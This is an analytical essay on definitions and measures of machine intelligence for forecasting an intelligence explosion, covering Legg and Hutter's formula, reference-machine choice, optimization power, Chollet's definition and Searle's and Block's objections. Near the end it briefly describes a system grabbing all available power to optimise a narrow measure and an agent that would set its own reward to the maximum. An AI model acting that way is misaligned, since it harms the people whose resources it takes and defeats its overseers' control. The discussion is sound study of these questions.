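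- They let rewards range from −1 to 1 and required that random actions earn zero on average.
- They limited the number of interactions and proposed a test that adapts to the subject's level, as some computerised exams do.

In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) tried a simplified version, without the adaptive part, on 20 people from a university department and on a Q-learning program. Each subject moved around seven networks of three to nine cells. Two characters, Good and Evil, followed repeating paths through the cells and left positive and negative rewards behind them. The subjects had to work out which character was which and predict where each would go. People earned 0.237 on average and the program earned 0.259, a difference that was not statistically significant.

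The comparison favoured the program in some ways, since the researchers had tried 400 combinations of settings to find ones that suited it. But they did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, and they concluded that the test was probably not general enough. Legg and Veness suspected that programs are better suited than people to the random patterns in these environments. A machine that beat everyone on a test like this could still fall well short of AI+, which must be more intelligent than the most intelligent human.

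### The No Free Lunch objection

Some critics think that no measure of this kind can work because of the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Roughly, it implies that if every possible problem counts equally, no method does better on average than any other. Suppose a player has seen a thousand zeros and must predict the next binary digit. If all sequences are equally likely, half of those that begin this way continue with another zero, so a player who ignores the thousand zeros does as well as one who learns from them. If that were true of all environments, no agent could be generally intelligent.

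Legg and Hutter answer that the theorem doesn't apply, because their formula weights environments unequally. A program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints a thousand zeros and then switches to ones, so the formula gives the endless zeros more weight, and an agent does better by continuing the pattern. They accept that someone might prove a broader theorem that limits all computable agents, but they knew of none.

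Their answer is correct, but it makes the formula depend heavily on its weights. Learning is worthwhile only because some environments count more than others, so there has to be a good reason for choosing these weights.

### The choice of reference machine

The weights depend on the reference machine, which the definition doesn't specify. Any reference machine can run another's programs with a translation program, so changing machines adds at most a fixed number of bits to K. Legg and Hutter expected this number to be small for reasonable machines. But K is an exponent in the formula, so even a modest number of bits can change a weight greatly. In the example of the simple game and chess, a difference of 35 bits changed the weight by a factor of about 34 billion.

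A small change to the reference machine reverses the result of that example. Suppose that on a new machine, the one-symbol program "0" produces chess, and for any program beginning with "1", the machine removes the "1" and runs the rest as before. Chess now has a complexity of 1 bit, and the simple game has a complexity of 6. The specialist scores 1 × 1/2, or 0.5. The learner scores 0.6 × 1/64 + 0.01 × 1/2, or about 0.014. The specialist now wins by a factor of 35, although the complexity of every other environment has risen by at most one bit.

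Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved how large the effect of such changes can be. Hutter had helped devise both AIXI and universal intelligence, so this was partly a criticism of his own work. The proof takes any computable policy, such as always doing nothing, and constructs a reference machine that gives a very large weight to an environment with a trap. This environment behaves normally as long as the agent follows the chosen policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it.

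A version of AIXI that uses this machine will follow the policy unless it expects almost no reward from doing so, because it expects to lose everything if it tries anything else. As long as it follows the policy, it also can't learn that the trap isn't there, because it sees the same things whether or not the trap exists.

Leike and Hutter draw these conclusions:

- A version of AIXI that uses a bad machine can score as close as one likes to the minimum on an ordinary machine's scale.
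- An ordinary AIXI can score almost zero on a bad machine's scale. It is enough to put nearly all the weight on an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever.
- For any computable policy, even doing nothing, there is a machine on whose scale it scores almost the maximum.

"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" concludes that universal intelligence is "entirely subjective". The formula gives a definite ranking of agents once somebody has chosen a universal Turing machine, but the choice of machine can put almost any agent at the top.

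### Can anyone choose the right machine?

One could object that these machines are contrived and that a sensible person would choose a simple one. Legg and Hutter had suggested limiting the machine's complexity, and expected switching between simple machines to have little effect on the scores of highly intelligent agents. The BF experiment gives this some support. The results stayed much the same when Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols the machine could write, swapped the order of observations and rewards, and allowed more computing time. But they acknowledge that these were all variations on one machine.

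It is hard to say what makes a machine natural. Markus Müller tried to answer this by looking at how easily machines can simulate one another. He imagined moving at random from machine to machine, with easy simulations more likely, and hoped the process would settle on a stable set of probabilities. Leike and Hutter report that no such probabilities exist. One could instead require a short translation to and from some trusted machine, but somebody would have to choose that machine. Bad machines can also be quite close to good ones. If the machine with the trap only has to make AIXI follow the policy when the policy's expected reward is more than a thousandth of the maximum, it can run an ordinary machine's programs with only about 10 extra bits.

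Another suggestion is to let agents practise on sample environments before the test. Legg and Veness expected that AIXI would then score well on any reference machine. Practice should help an agent that merely has mistaken expectations, but it may not help one that avoids experimenting during practice because it expects to end up in the trap. Leike and Hutter think that extra exploration would relieve AIXI's problem, but an agent that explores enough to overcome any starting bias would have to take actions that it expects to be very harmful or dangerous. Changing the agent also doesn't settle which scale is right.

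Recent work has questioned the weights on other grounds. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for weighting those environments. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) points out that adding up the results assumes that success in one environment is comparable with success in another. The formula would still need this assumption even if everyone agreed on a reference machine.

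Other researchers keep the idea of an average but choose the tasks themselves. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) calls Legg and Hutter's score "practically uncomputable" and replaces it with a finite list of tasks, each with a difficulty weight and a result between 0 and 1. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) cites Legg and Hutter's definition and then averages language models' results on tests of knowledge and common sense, coding, and mathematical reasoning.

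A list of tasks is no less arbitrary than a reference machine, but it's much easier to inspect. Anyone can see that a list contains three coding tests and no laboratory work, but few people could tell from the design of a theoretical computer which abilities it favours. Legg and Veness considered using a complex reference machine that resembles the real world, so that each challenge would be as likely in the test as in life. They chose a simple machine partly because a realistic one would be far harder to build. For a forecast of an intelligence explosion, even a realistic machine might give too little weight to AI research, which is rare but is the activity that drives the loop. A forecaster who chooses the tasks directly can give AI research as much weight as the argument requires.

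## Should a definition of intelligence count the resources used?

A forecaster who chooses the tasks must still decide whether a system's score should depend on how much computing power it uses. The universal intelligence measure ignores computing power. Some researchers object that a system is more intelligent if it gets the same result with less computing power.

### The case for leaving resources out

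The inventor Ray Kurzweil defined intelligence as the ability to make the best use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals. Legg and Hutter reply that including such limits in the definition is "either superfluous, or wrong". If computing power is always limited, every real machine already works within that limit, so a definition needn't mention it. If it isn't, and someone discovers a vastly more powerful way to compute, it would be odd to say that the resulting astonishing machines were not intelligent.

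They also imagine a rat that can learn and solve problems as well as a person. We wouldn't call the rat more intelligent than a human just because its brain is much smaller than ours.

That seems right about how people use the word. But a rat's brain weighs about 2 grams and a human brain about 1,400, so anyone who found such a rat would want to know what a brain of the same design could do at human size. A forecast of an intelligence explosion depends on questions like this. The argument that limits are superfluous has a similar weakness. All real machines have limits, but some have thousands of times as much computing power as others. A forecaster can't use a score that ignores this difference to predict what the weaker machine would do with the stronger one's computing power.

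Legg and Hutter say a key goal of AI is to find algorithms that achieve the most intelligence per unit of computing, but they don't want to make efficiency part of the definition of intelligence.

### Optimization power in bits

Yudkowsky once heard a senior AI researcher suggest measuring a system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. Yudkowsky thought this confused the resources a system uses with what it achieves. In *Optimization* (2008), he proposed measuring what the system achieves and dividing that by the resources it uses.

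He called the achievement optimization power, which is how far a system can push outcomes towards the ones it ranks highly. To measure it, count the possible outcomes, and count how many of them the system ranks at least as highly as the one it got. Then:

optimization power in bits = log₂ (all possible outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)

Suppose a program designs an AI training run by setting ten on/off switches, which allows 2¹⁰ = 1,024 designs. Finding the best design scores 10 bits, because only one design in 1,024 is that good. Finding the second-best scores 9 bits, because two designs are at least that good, and finding one that only just makes the better half scores 1 bit. Each extra bit halves the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good, so a 20-bit result is about one in a million.

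The measure needs only a ranking of outcomes, which helps in comparing systems with different preferences. *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky's later reply to the economist Robin Hanson, notes that multiplying all of a system's utilities (the numerical values it puts on outcomes) by five leaves its preferences unchanged, so one system's total can't be compared directly with another's. Measuring in bits avoids this problem, although *Measuring Optimization Power* says that nobody can calculate the number of bits exactly for most real problems.

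Like the choice of reference machine, the choice of what to count as a separate outcome can change a system's score. If each of the 1,023 inferior designs came in two colours and the best came in only one, there would be 2,047 outcomes. Finding the best would then score almost 11 bits instead of 10, even though the system was no more skilled.

Shane Legg raised a deeper problem in a comment on *Optimization*. A tiny target in a huge space can be trivial to find if the space has a simple structure, such as a smooth slope that leads to the best point, while a larger target can be practically impossible to find if the structure is misleading. For example, finding the number closest to zero counts as about 20 bits of optimization among a million candidates and about 30 among a billion, but a program that always answers "zero" gets the right answer in both cases.

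A commenter on Yudkowsky's reply to Hanson compared two tasks that each require producing ten million binary digits. In the first, all the digits must be the same. Only two sequences qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, although a few lines of code can do it. In the second, the digits must form a sound file of a pleasant song. Far more sequences qualify, so success scores fewer bits, even though most people would consider this task much harder.

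Yudkowsky answered that the repeated digits seem easy only because we see the shortcut. A system that could only guess, and learn whether each guess was right, would find that task harder than the song. His answer defends using bits to measure how rare a result is. But a forecaster wants to know which systems can find shortcuts in unfamiliar problems, and a count of bits on one problem doesn't show that. Testing a system on many different problems helps, because a program that always answers "zero" will fail most of them.

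### What happens when you divide

Yudkowsky's full definition of intelligence is "efficient cross-domain optimization". "Cross-domain" means that the system can optimize in many areas, and "efficient" means that it does so without using too many resources. Muehlhauser and Salamon adopted this definition in their work on the intelligence explosion, as did Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* describes two imaginary agents that are equally good at getting what they want, although one needs far more resources. The one that needs fewer seems to be acting more intelligently.

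Resources are worth counting because otherwise, as another commenter told Yudkowsky, the "best" method is usually to try every possibility and keep the winner. Yudkowsky's own example is natural selection. It produced butterflies that no engineer can match, but he calls it stupid by human standards because it needed billions of years and an enormous number of trials.

But dividing by resources can rank a simple device above a far more capable program if the device uses few enough resources. Suppose a thermostat achieves 1 bit with a single operation, and a program that designs AI systems achieves 1,000 bits with 10¹⁵ operations. The thermostat achieves a trillion times as many bits per operation. Matt Mahoney made a similar point in a mailing-list discussion of output per unit of resources. He wrote a one-line program that prints the word "paperclip" forever, which would count as intelligent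 by that standard because it produces a great deal of text with very little computing.

Hanson told Yudkowsky that simply dividing by resources made little sense, and Yudkowsky conceded that it was "a very naive method". He gave the example of one mind that achieves 40 bits with a trillion operations and another that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. The ratios are equal, but the second mind may be much better designed. Because bits are logarithms, its result is about a trillion times rarer, with only twice the computing. Yudkowsky instead proposed ranking systems by how well they perform with the same resources, and accepted that this might not give every system a number.

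Holding the budget fixed rules out the thermostat, which can't do anything more with 10¹⁵ operations than with one. One can also fix the level of performance and ask which system reaches it with the fewest resources. Even so, the ranking may depend on the budget, just as MC-AIXI's rank depended on how long it had to learn. Hanson's alternative was an economist's production function, which gives a system's output for each combination of inputs. A forecaster can apply this idea by plotting what a system achieves against the computing power it uses. That keeps resources out of the definition of intelligence, as Legg and Hutter wanted, while still including them in the forecast.

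### Two chess programs

Muehlhauser and Salamon compare two chess programs that played at Kasparov's level. Deep Blue did so in 1997 using about 1.5 trillion instructions per second, and Deep Junior did so in 2003 using about 15 billion, a hundredth as many. The comparison is rough, since Deep Blue won its match and Deep Junior drew, and Deep Blue relied on chips made specially for chess. Still, the two programs were about equally good at chess if the definition counts only performance, while Deep Junior was about a hundred times better if performance is divided by computing power.

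Whether or not a definition of intelligence counts resources, it doesn't determine how well Deep Junior would have played with a hundred times the computing power. The program would presumably have played better, but not a hundred times better by any ordinary standard. If looking one move further ahead multiplies the work by six, a hundredfold increase in computing power lets a program look only two or three moves further. How much an efficiency gain improves capability depends on the problem, and forecasters have to measure it.

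### Counting experience instead of computing

The AI researcher François Chollet proposed counting different resources. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills over a range of tasks. A system does well if it reaches a given level of skill with little built-in knowledge and little experience, on tasks that differ a lot from what it has already seen. In simplified form, each task contributes:

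difficulty of generalising to the task ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience)

The full formula also weights tasks by their value and averages over different courses of training.

Suppose two programs start with the same small amount of built-in knowledge and learn an unfamiliar game to the same standard, but one needs 20 practice games and the other needs 20 million. Chollet would call the first far more intelligent, though a test given after training would not distinguish them. He argued that developers can reach almost any level of skill at a particular task with enough data or built-in knowledge, so skill alone is weak evidence of how well a system would handle a new task. OpenAI's program for the video game *Dota 2* beat the world champions in 2019 after about 45,000 years' worth of simulated play.

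This definition handles devices that use few resources better than Yudkowsky's ratio does. Mahoney's paperclip program scores zero because printing the word it already contains requires no generalising. But applying the definition requires measuring built-in knowledge, and Chollet's formal version relies on the same kind of incomputable complexity as universal intelligence. His ARC puzzles are a practical substitute. Test-takers see only a few examples of each puzzle and need only basic knowledge, such as what an object is and how to count.

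Legg and Hutter's formula already rewards fast learners, but it doesn't penalise built-in knowledge. It would give the maximum score even to a machine that looked up all its answers in a gigantic table.

How much Chollet's definition matters for forecasting an intelligence explosion depends on how much practice AI research allows. A machine that needs a million attempts can still learn to write faster code if each attempt takes a second to check, but it can't learn to design large training runs that way when each run takes a month. A machine with vast knowledge may still do useful research even if it learns slowly, however much training it needed to acquire that knowledge. Chollet's definition is therefore more useful for identifying machines that could cope when research moves beyond what people already know than for judging how much a machine can contribute today.

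### More capable, more numerous or faster

Suppose a data centre has just enough computing power to run one AI researcher, and somebody finds a way to run it with a tenth of that power. The owners could now run ten copies, or perhaps one copy at ten times the speed. They could also run a larger, more capable system that would previously have needed more computing power than they had. All three might speed up AI research, but only the third clearly makes an individual researcher more intelligent.

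Chalmers therefore distinguished a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion. He argued that either could in principle happen without the other, though each would help the other. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, defined a speed explosion as a rapid increase in computing resources, and traced an argument for one to Ray Solomonoff. If computer speeds double with every two years of research, and AI researchers run on the computers they improve, the first doubling takes two years. The researchers then work twice as fast, without needing to become any cleverer, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. If this continued, computer speed would become infinite after four years. Hutter expects physics to prevent that, but computers could still become enormously faster first.

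To isolate the effect of speed, Hutter imagined a simulated world full of intelligent programs. If its owners speed up the whole world equally, the inhabitants notice only that events outside seem to slow down. If the owners speed up just one inhabitant, it has more time to think between observations and should make better decisions. A chess opponent would see it play better moves in the same number of minutes. Hutter concluded that speed and intelligence are hard to separate clearly.

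An AI researcher that thinks a hundred times faster than a person is like the inhabitant who speeds up alone. It could do a century's worth of thinking in a year, but a month's wait for the result of a training run would feel like more than eight years. It would probably plan its experiments very carefully, but it would still need some of the results.

Running more copies also has limits. Hutter observes that an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but that adding people to a decision does not clearly improve it. A million copies of an average researcher could transform AI research without any of them reaching AI+, the level above the most intelligent human. If the whole group counts as one system, however, it might qualify as AI+. Forecasters should specify whether they are counting individual copies or the group, because otherwise readers could disagree about whether a data centre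 running many fast copies fulfils the forecast.

### How fast is efficiency improving?

AI researchers use "algorithmic efficiency" to mean how much performance a system gets from each operation. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) observed that it improves separately from hardware and that the gains from the two multiply. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites estimates that algorithmic efficiency roughly triples each year and that the computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold. Together, these would cut the cost of training a system to a given capability to about a quarter each year.

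Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, compared with threefold in the older estimate. They put 179 AI models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 tests. The scale doesn't factor in how much computing each model used, so they could compare capability with computing afterwards. At the sixfold rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 3 × 10²⁴ in two years, a thirty-sixth as many. At the threefold rate, it would take a ninth as many.

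A sixfold gain in efficiency does not mean a sixfold gain in intelligence. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 points a year, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, and that includes the effect of spending more on computing. Efficiency multiplied each year, while capability rose by a roughly constant amount. That amount depends on how the researchers built their scale, so this doesn't prove that intelligence grows slowly, but it does mean that we can't infer the growth of intelligence directly from the growth of efficiency.

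The latest evidence from inside an AI company suggests that efficiency has mattered even more than outsiders thought. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and public estimates of their training computation were typically too high. If outsiders overestimated the computation behind recent models more than they did for older ones, they also underestimated how fast efficiency was improving.

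Greater efficiency makes one of Chalmers's defeaters harder to bring about. Governments that wanted to prevent an explosion might try to monitor every computer cluster large enough to train a dangerous system. As efficiency improves, smaller clusters can train such a system, so the governments would have to monitor more of them.

In Hutter's view, an intelligence explosion on fixed computing resources "seems implausible", even with better algorithms. That looks too pessimistic if rapid progress in efficiency can continue, because a few years of sixfold gains would let the same computers train far more capable systems. But researchers made those gains while their supply of computing was growing, and they needed much of it for experiments. Kaplan still considers computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research. If the supply stopped growing, AI researchers might find improvements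 more slowly, and forecasters can't infer from the past rate how much more slowly.

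## Why can the forecast leave consciousness and understanding out?

A forecaster can measure a machine's computing power from the outside. Nobody knows how to measure consciousness that way, or understanding, if understanding means anything more than giving good answers. Many people who discuss the intelligence explosion leave both out of their definition of intelligence. Their reasoning has three steps:

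1. The forecast concerns what machines will produce, such as proofs, programs and designs for better machines.
2. People can describe and check these outputs without knowing whether the machine felt or understood anything while producing them.
3. Therefore, whether the forecast comes true depends only on the outputs.

This argument establishes what would count as an intelligence explosion, but not whether unconscious machines could cause one. If only conscious systems could design good AI, the conclusion would still hold, but forecasters would also have to predict when machines will become conscious. Some people will also reject the argument's first step because they want to know whether the future will contain greater minds as well as better inventions. That is a different question, and it can't be answered by listing inventions.

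### From Turing to Chalmers

In a 1949 lecture, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it had felt, and knew that it had done so. Turing (1950) replied that, on the most extreme version of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be that machine. We would also be unable to be sure that other people think, though we politely assume they do.

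Turing expected Jefferson to accept a less demanding test, and suggested an oral exam. An examiner asks a sonnet's author why it compares someone to a summer's day and not a spring day, and the author answers that "a spring day" wouldn't scan. The examiner says "a winter's day" would scan, and the author replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. Teachers already use questions like these to find out whether a student understands something or has learned it by rote. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call a machine an "easy contrivance" if it could keep answering like this.

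Turing agreed that consciousness was mysterious, but he didn't think anyone had to solve that mystery before answering his question. He also described a machine that observes the results of its own behaviour and changes its programs to achieve some purpose more effectively. This is a modest version of the forecast's loop of self-improvement, and he described it without mentioning feelings.

But conversation is a weak test of a machine, because people are easy to fool. In the 1960s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and replying with stock questions. His secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. The second step of the argument is more secure when the machine produces something like a chip design, which either works or doesn't, regardless of how the machine comes across to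 people.

In an FAQ, Bostrom (1998) defined superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity and social skills. He noted that this definition leaves open how the intellect works and whether it is conscious. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he also described his definition as "noncommittal regarding qualia", the felt qualities of experience. He added in a footnote that he thought a machine could have thoughts that were truly about something, but that this seemed irrelevant to the book's concerns.

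Legg and Hutter wanted to build powerful and flexible machines, so consciousness, emotion and free will mattered to them only if they measurably affected performance. If creativity helps an agent cope with a difficult environment, for example, the agent's score already includes that benefit. Legg and Hutter added that something irrelevant to their goal might still exist.

The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block each objected that a machine could behave exactly like a person and still have no mind. Chalmers thought both objections failed, but he measured intelligence by behaviour so that his argument wouldn't depend on that. He wrote that machines with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the rest of the world whether or not they were truly conscious or intelligent.

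When the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield later worried that AI would lack understanding, Chalmers replied that his argument also works if intelligence is equated with understanding. Emulating a brain would give a machine human-level understanding, engineers could then improve on it, and machines that understood more could build machines that understood more still. But this version works only if an emulated brain understands, which Searle denied. The version about outputs is safer because it doesn't need that assumption, but its conclusion is more modest. It doesn't show that a superintelligence would have a wise mind.

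### What chess programs show

In 2012 Muehlhauser and Salamon made the same point with chess programs, which can beat the world champion whether or not they experience anything.

Searle argued that Deep Blue did not literally play chess, because it was conscious of nothing. To play chess, he said, Kasparov has to be conscious that he is playing, that he has moved a certain pawn and that a knight is threatening his queen. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) responds with a story about a person trapped on a giant chessboard, where Deep Blue controls a robotic knight that could crush them. That person would care which outcomes Deep Blue tends to bring about and how good it is at bringing them about, not whether it meets somebody's definition of a chess player.

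One can also accept Searle's wording. Even if Deep Blue only emitted moves in 1997 and Kasparov was the only one playing, Kasparov still lost the match. Likewise, if machines can't literally do research, the forecast becomes a prediction that they will emit better AI designs than researchers do, and the consequences are the same.

Deep Blue shows that people can describe and predict superhuman performance at a demanding mental task without referring to conscious experience. This holds whether or not Deep Blue was conscious, though few people believe it was. The example doesn't show that the same is true of other mental work, since AI research is much less uniform than chess.

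### The Chinese room

In his best-known argument, published in 1980 in *Minds, Brains and Programs*, Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a supply of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and he looks up the shapes in the rulebook and passes out the characters it specifies. His answers are as convincing as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running a program does only what he does in the room, so running a program can't be enough to make a computer understand.

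Times Higher Education's *Output*, a review of a book marking the argument's 21st anniversary, gives the reasoning behind the story. Computer programs consist of syntax, or formal rules for handling symbols, while minds have semantics, or meaning. Syntax isn't sufficient for semantics, so programs aren't minds.

A common reply is that Searle is only one part of the room, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and still not understand Chinese. His critics can respond that his head would then contain a second system that does understand it, even though he doesn't. Dennett thought almost everyone who knew the field had dismissed the argument long ago, while Searle maintained that none of the attacks had succeeded.

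Forecasters don't have to decide who is right, because Searle's story assumes that the room gives excellent answers. He was arguing against what he called strong AI, the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands. He didn't object in that article to weak AI, which treats computers as tools for studying the mind.

Legg and Hutter reply that if the Chinese room performs as well as someone who understands Chinese, its lack of understanding doesn't matter in practice. They also aren't sure how anyone would define "understanding" if it had no measurable effects. If it does have measurable effects in some well-defined situation, their formula includes that situation, so the score partly measures understanding.

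Suppose people outside Searle's Chinese room ask for a better method of training AI systems. If the method they receive works, engineers can use it to train a more capable system, even though the man who copied out the characters doesn't understand them. This answers Searle's argument only as an objection to the forecast. He could still be right that nobody in the room understands anything, and that would matter a great deal to someone who wanted companionship from an AI system.

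### Block's lookup table

Searle's rulebook might contain very sophisticated rules, but in 1981 Block described a machine with almost none. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, he considered the view that intelligence, at least in conversation, is the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. He chose the word "capacity" because someone who is paralysed or pretending to be stupid may still be intelligent.

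Block's programmers list every conversation two people could type in an hour, provided at least one of them always responds sensibly. To keep the personality consistent, they might give the machine the replies Block's Aunt Bertha would make. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types that conversation's second sentence. After the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences, picks one of those and types its fourth sentence, and so on until the hour is up.

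The machine always responds sensibly, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". If it replies with a clever pun, a programmer thought of the pun and put it on the list. Block compared the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man may appear to be a genius, but he is only relaying the grandmasters' moves.

Legg and Hutter call their approach "unabashedly functional" and admit that Block's argument could challenge any test based only on external behaviour. They reply that an agent with a very high universal intelligence score can, by definition, succeed in a huge range of environments, and they don't care whether it does so with a clever algorithm or an enormous lookup table.

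Block and the forecasters partly mean different things by "intelligent." Block meant having thought or reason, and he specifically excluded the sense in which one person is more intelligent than another. Forecasters need that comparative sense to say that AI+ exceeds the most intelligent human. Block may be right that his machine has no thoughts, but it could still rank above every person on a scale of performance.

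Block's point about the pun matters more to the forecast, because it implies that a lookup table can store the results of an intelligence explosion but can't drive one. If somebody asks the machine to design a better AI system, it can give a good answer only if its programmers have already written that answer down. They would have had to do the research for every step of the explosion before the machine could take the first. Block allows that it is logically possible for a suitable list to arise by accident, but forecasters don't need to plan for that.

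### How large the table would be

Two people typing for an hour might produce about 10,000 characters between them. If they use 30 symbols (the 26 letters, a space and a few punctuation marks), there are 30 possibilities for each character, so the number of possible exchanges is:

30^10,000 = 10^(10,000 × log₁₀ 30) ≈ 10^(10,000 × 1.4771) ≈ 10^14,771

The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. If each atom stored one entry of the table, the atoms would run out at about 54 characters, which is shorter than many sentences.

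This figure is too high in one respect, because most strings of 10,000 characters are gibberish. Legg and Hutter mention that people who use everything they know about language and the world can compress English to about one bit per character. At that rate, there are only about 2^10,000, or 10^3,010, plausible exchanges of this length. Block's paper includes an even lower estimate of 10^1,500 conversations, which assumes that there are 10^15 meaningful 20-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them. However, a judge can type gibberish, and the machine must have a sensible response to that too.

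Block also suggested storing the conversations as a branching tree, so that the machine needs only one reply to each thing the judge might say. If the judge types half of the 10,000 characters, the tree has about 30^5,000, or 10^7,386, final branches. This total has half as many digits as before, but the tree is still impossible to build.

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber used physics to estimate the longest test such a machine could pass. His first estimate relied on the age of the universe. He shortened it in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) by including the time needed to move information. He put the limit at a few seconds in his 2015 paper, *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence*, and remarked that a test that short is not a Turing test.

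### Does the size limit answer Block?

Block had expected this objection. He replied that the machine had to be only logically possible, not physically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and an imaginary counterexample is enough to refute such a claim. He also suggested, less persuasively, that matter in some part of the universe might be infinitely divisible, so that creatures the size of electrons could record the conversations in a space no larger than a human head.

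Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had written that the task of intelligence is to avert the exponential explosion of search. Block therefore considered changing the definition to require that a system respond sensibly without needing resources that grow exponentially with the length of the task. But some version of his machine might meet this requirement if the system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough. If the system has to avoid the explosion altogether, people might fail too, since our brains may also use methods that work only because everyday tasks are short. He added that anyone who adopts the requirement has conceded his main point, because the requirement refers to how the system works inside.

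Shieber's calculation avoids these problems because it doesn't change the definition. It shows that any real machine that can converse sensibly for an hour must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations. Block could agree with that and still be right about what "intelligence" means. But forecasters care about machines that somebody might build, so Shieber's answer is more useful to them.

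The size limit is also more useful in one way than Legg and Hutter's approach, which ignores how a machine works inside. They are right to ignore this for a machine that succeeds across all the environments in their formula, but testers see only a sample of environments and have to guess about the rest. A machine with a stored table of answers could pass a known test of 1,000 questions and fail the 1,001st. Forecasters therefore have a practical reason to care how a machine gets its answers, even if they define intelligence by results. The size limit helps them only when the questions are new and there are far too many possible questions for anyone to store the answers.

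Indifference is the better answer to another of Block's examples. He imagined a computer that calculates the path of every particle in a person's body and uses the result to control a robot, which would behave exactly as that person would. Block thought the computer would not be intelligent, because while the person would be doing philosophy, the computer would only be calculating the paths of particles. A limit on the size of tables doesn't rule this machine out, because a machine that could simulate a person for an hour might continue for a decade with the same equipment. It might be impossible to build for other reasons. But if it could be built and the person was an AI researcher, it would produce new research, and forecasters would have to count that research whether or not they agreed with Block.

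### Searle's review of *Superintelligence*

Searle reviewed Bostrom's book in The New York Review of Books in October 2014. The Hedgehog Review's *john searle and the threat of artificial intelligence* (2014) explains that Searle relied on a distinction between features that exist independently of observers and features that depend on them. A mountain is there whatever anyone thinks of it, but paper is money only because people treat it as money. Searle put the intelligence of computers in the same category as money, because the electrical changes inside the machine are real but count as calculation or chess only because people interpret them that way.

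Searle concluded that superintelligent computers would have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". He thought a machine could destroy us out of malice only if its malice were real, which would require consciousness. People could program robots to kill everyone in sight, but the robots could not decide to do so themselves. Levine, in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, restates the argument sympathetically. On this account, computers have no will, so they are dangerous only when people misuse them, like fires and nuclear reactions.

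Searle granted, however, that behaviour is enough for many purposes. If a computer can fly planes, drive cars and win at chess, he asked, who cares whether it is conscious? The same seems true of designing computers. In his review, he therefore objects to one reason for fearing superintelligent machines, but gives no reason to think that machines won't design better machines.

A machine doesn't need a will of its own to get started, because people can run it. Chalmers includes a lack of will among the things that could prevent an intelligence explosion, but a machine without desires wouldn't refuse to work. Whether it runs depends on people's motives, and AI companies have plenty of motivation to run it.

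Bill Hibbard and MIRI both replied to Searle that AI can be dangerous without malice. In *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (2014), Hibbard, a computer scientist, argued that the danger of AI lies in its behaviour. He wrote that self-driving cars were already dangerous enough for Google to put great effort into making them safe, and that computers running the whole world economy would be far more dangerous. MIRI cited Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 because faulty code made millions of trades. It also noted that people can predict how a bear will behave without knowing whether it is conscious.

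Stuart Russell explained how harm could result from competence alone. His concern was "the ability to make high-quality decisions", meaning decisions that score well on a measure the designer has presumably chosen. If the measure leaves out something people care about, a system that maximises it will often push that thing to an extreme. For example, engineers might ask a system to make a training run as short as possible and forget to mention electricity. If using more power makes the run even slightly shorter, the system will use all the power it can get.

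Searle could reasonably describe these cases as human error, since people wrote the trading code and chose the measure. That description may help decide who should pay, but it doesn't make such accidents less likely or give any reason to expect them to stay small as machines become more capable.

### Do goals bring the mind back in?

The working definition refers to achieving goals, and optimization power depends on which outcomes a system ranks highly. Goals and preferences are ordinarily states of mind, so a critic could say that these definitions depend on what they are supposed to leave out.

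Legg and Hutter avoid this because their environments supply the goal as a reward, and the mathematics doesn't require the reward to feel good.

Legg and Hutter admit that having the environment give out rewards is less natural outside a test. When a person touches something hot, for example, the person's own body turns the event into pain. Legg and Hutter think a more accurate framework would include a separate goal system, which would observe the state of the environment and reward the agent accordingly. This system has to be outside the agent's control, because an agent that could set its own reward would give itself the maximum, which they compare to a person taking drugs. The goal system can be very simple, such as a counter that goes up by one whenever the program wins at chess.

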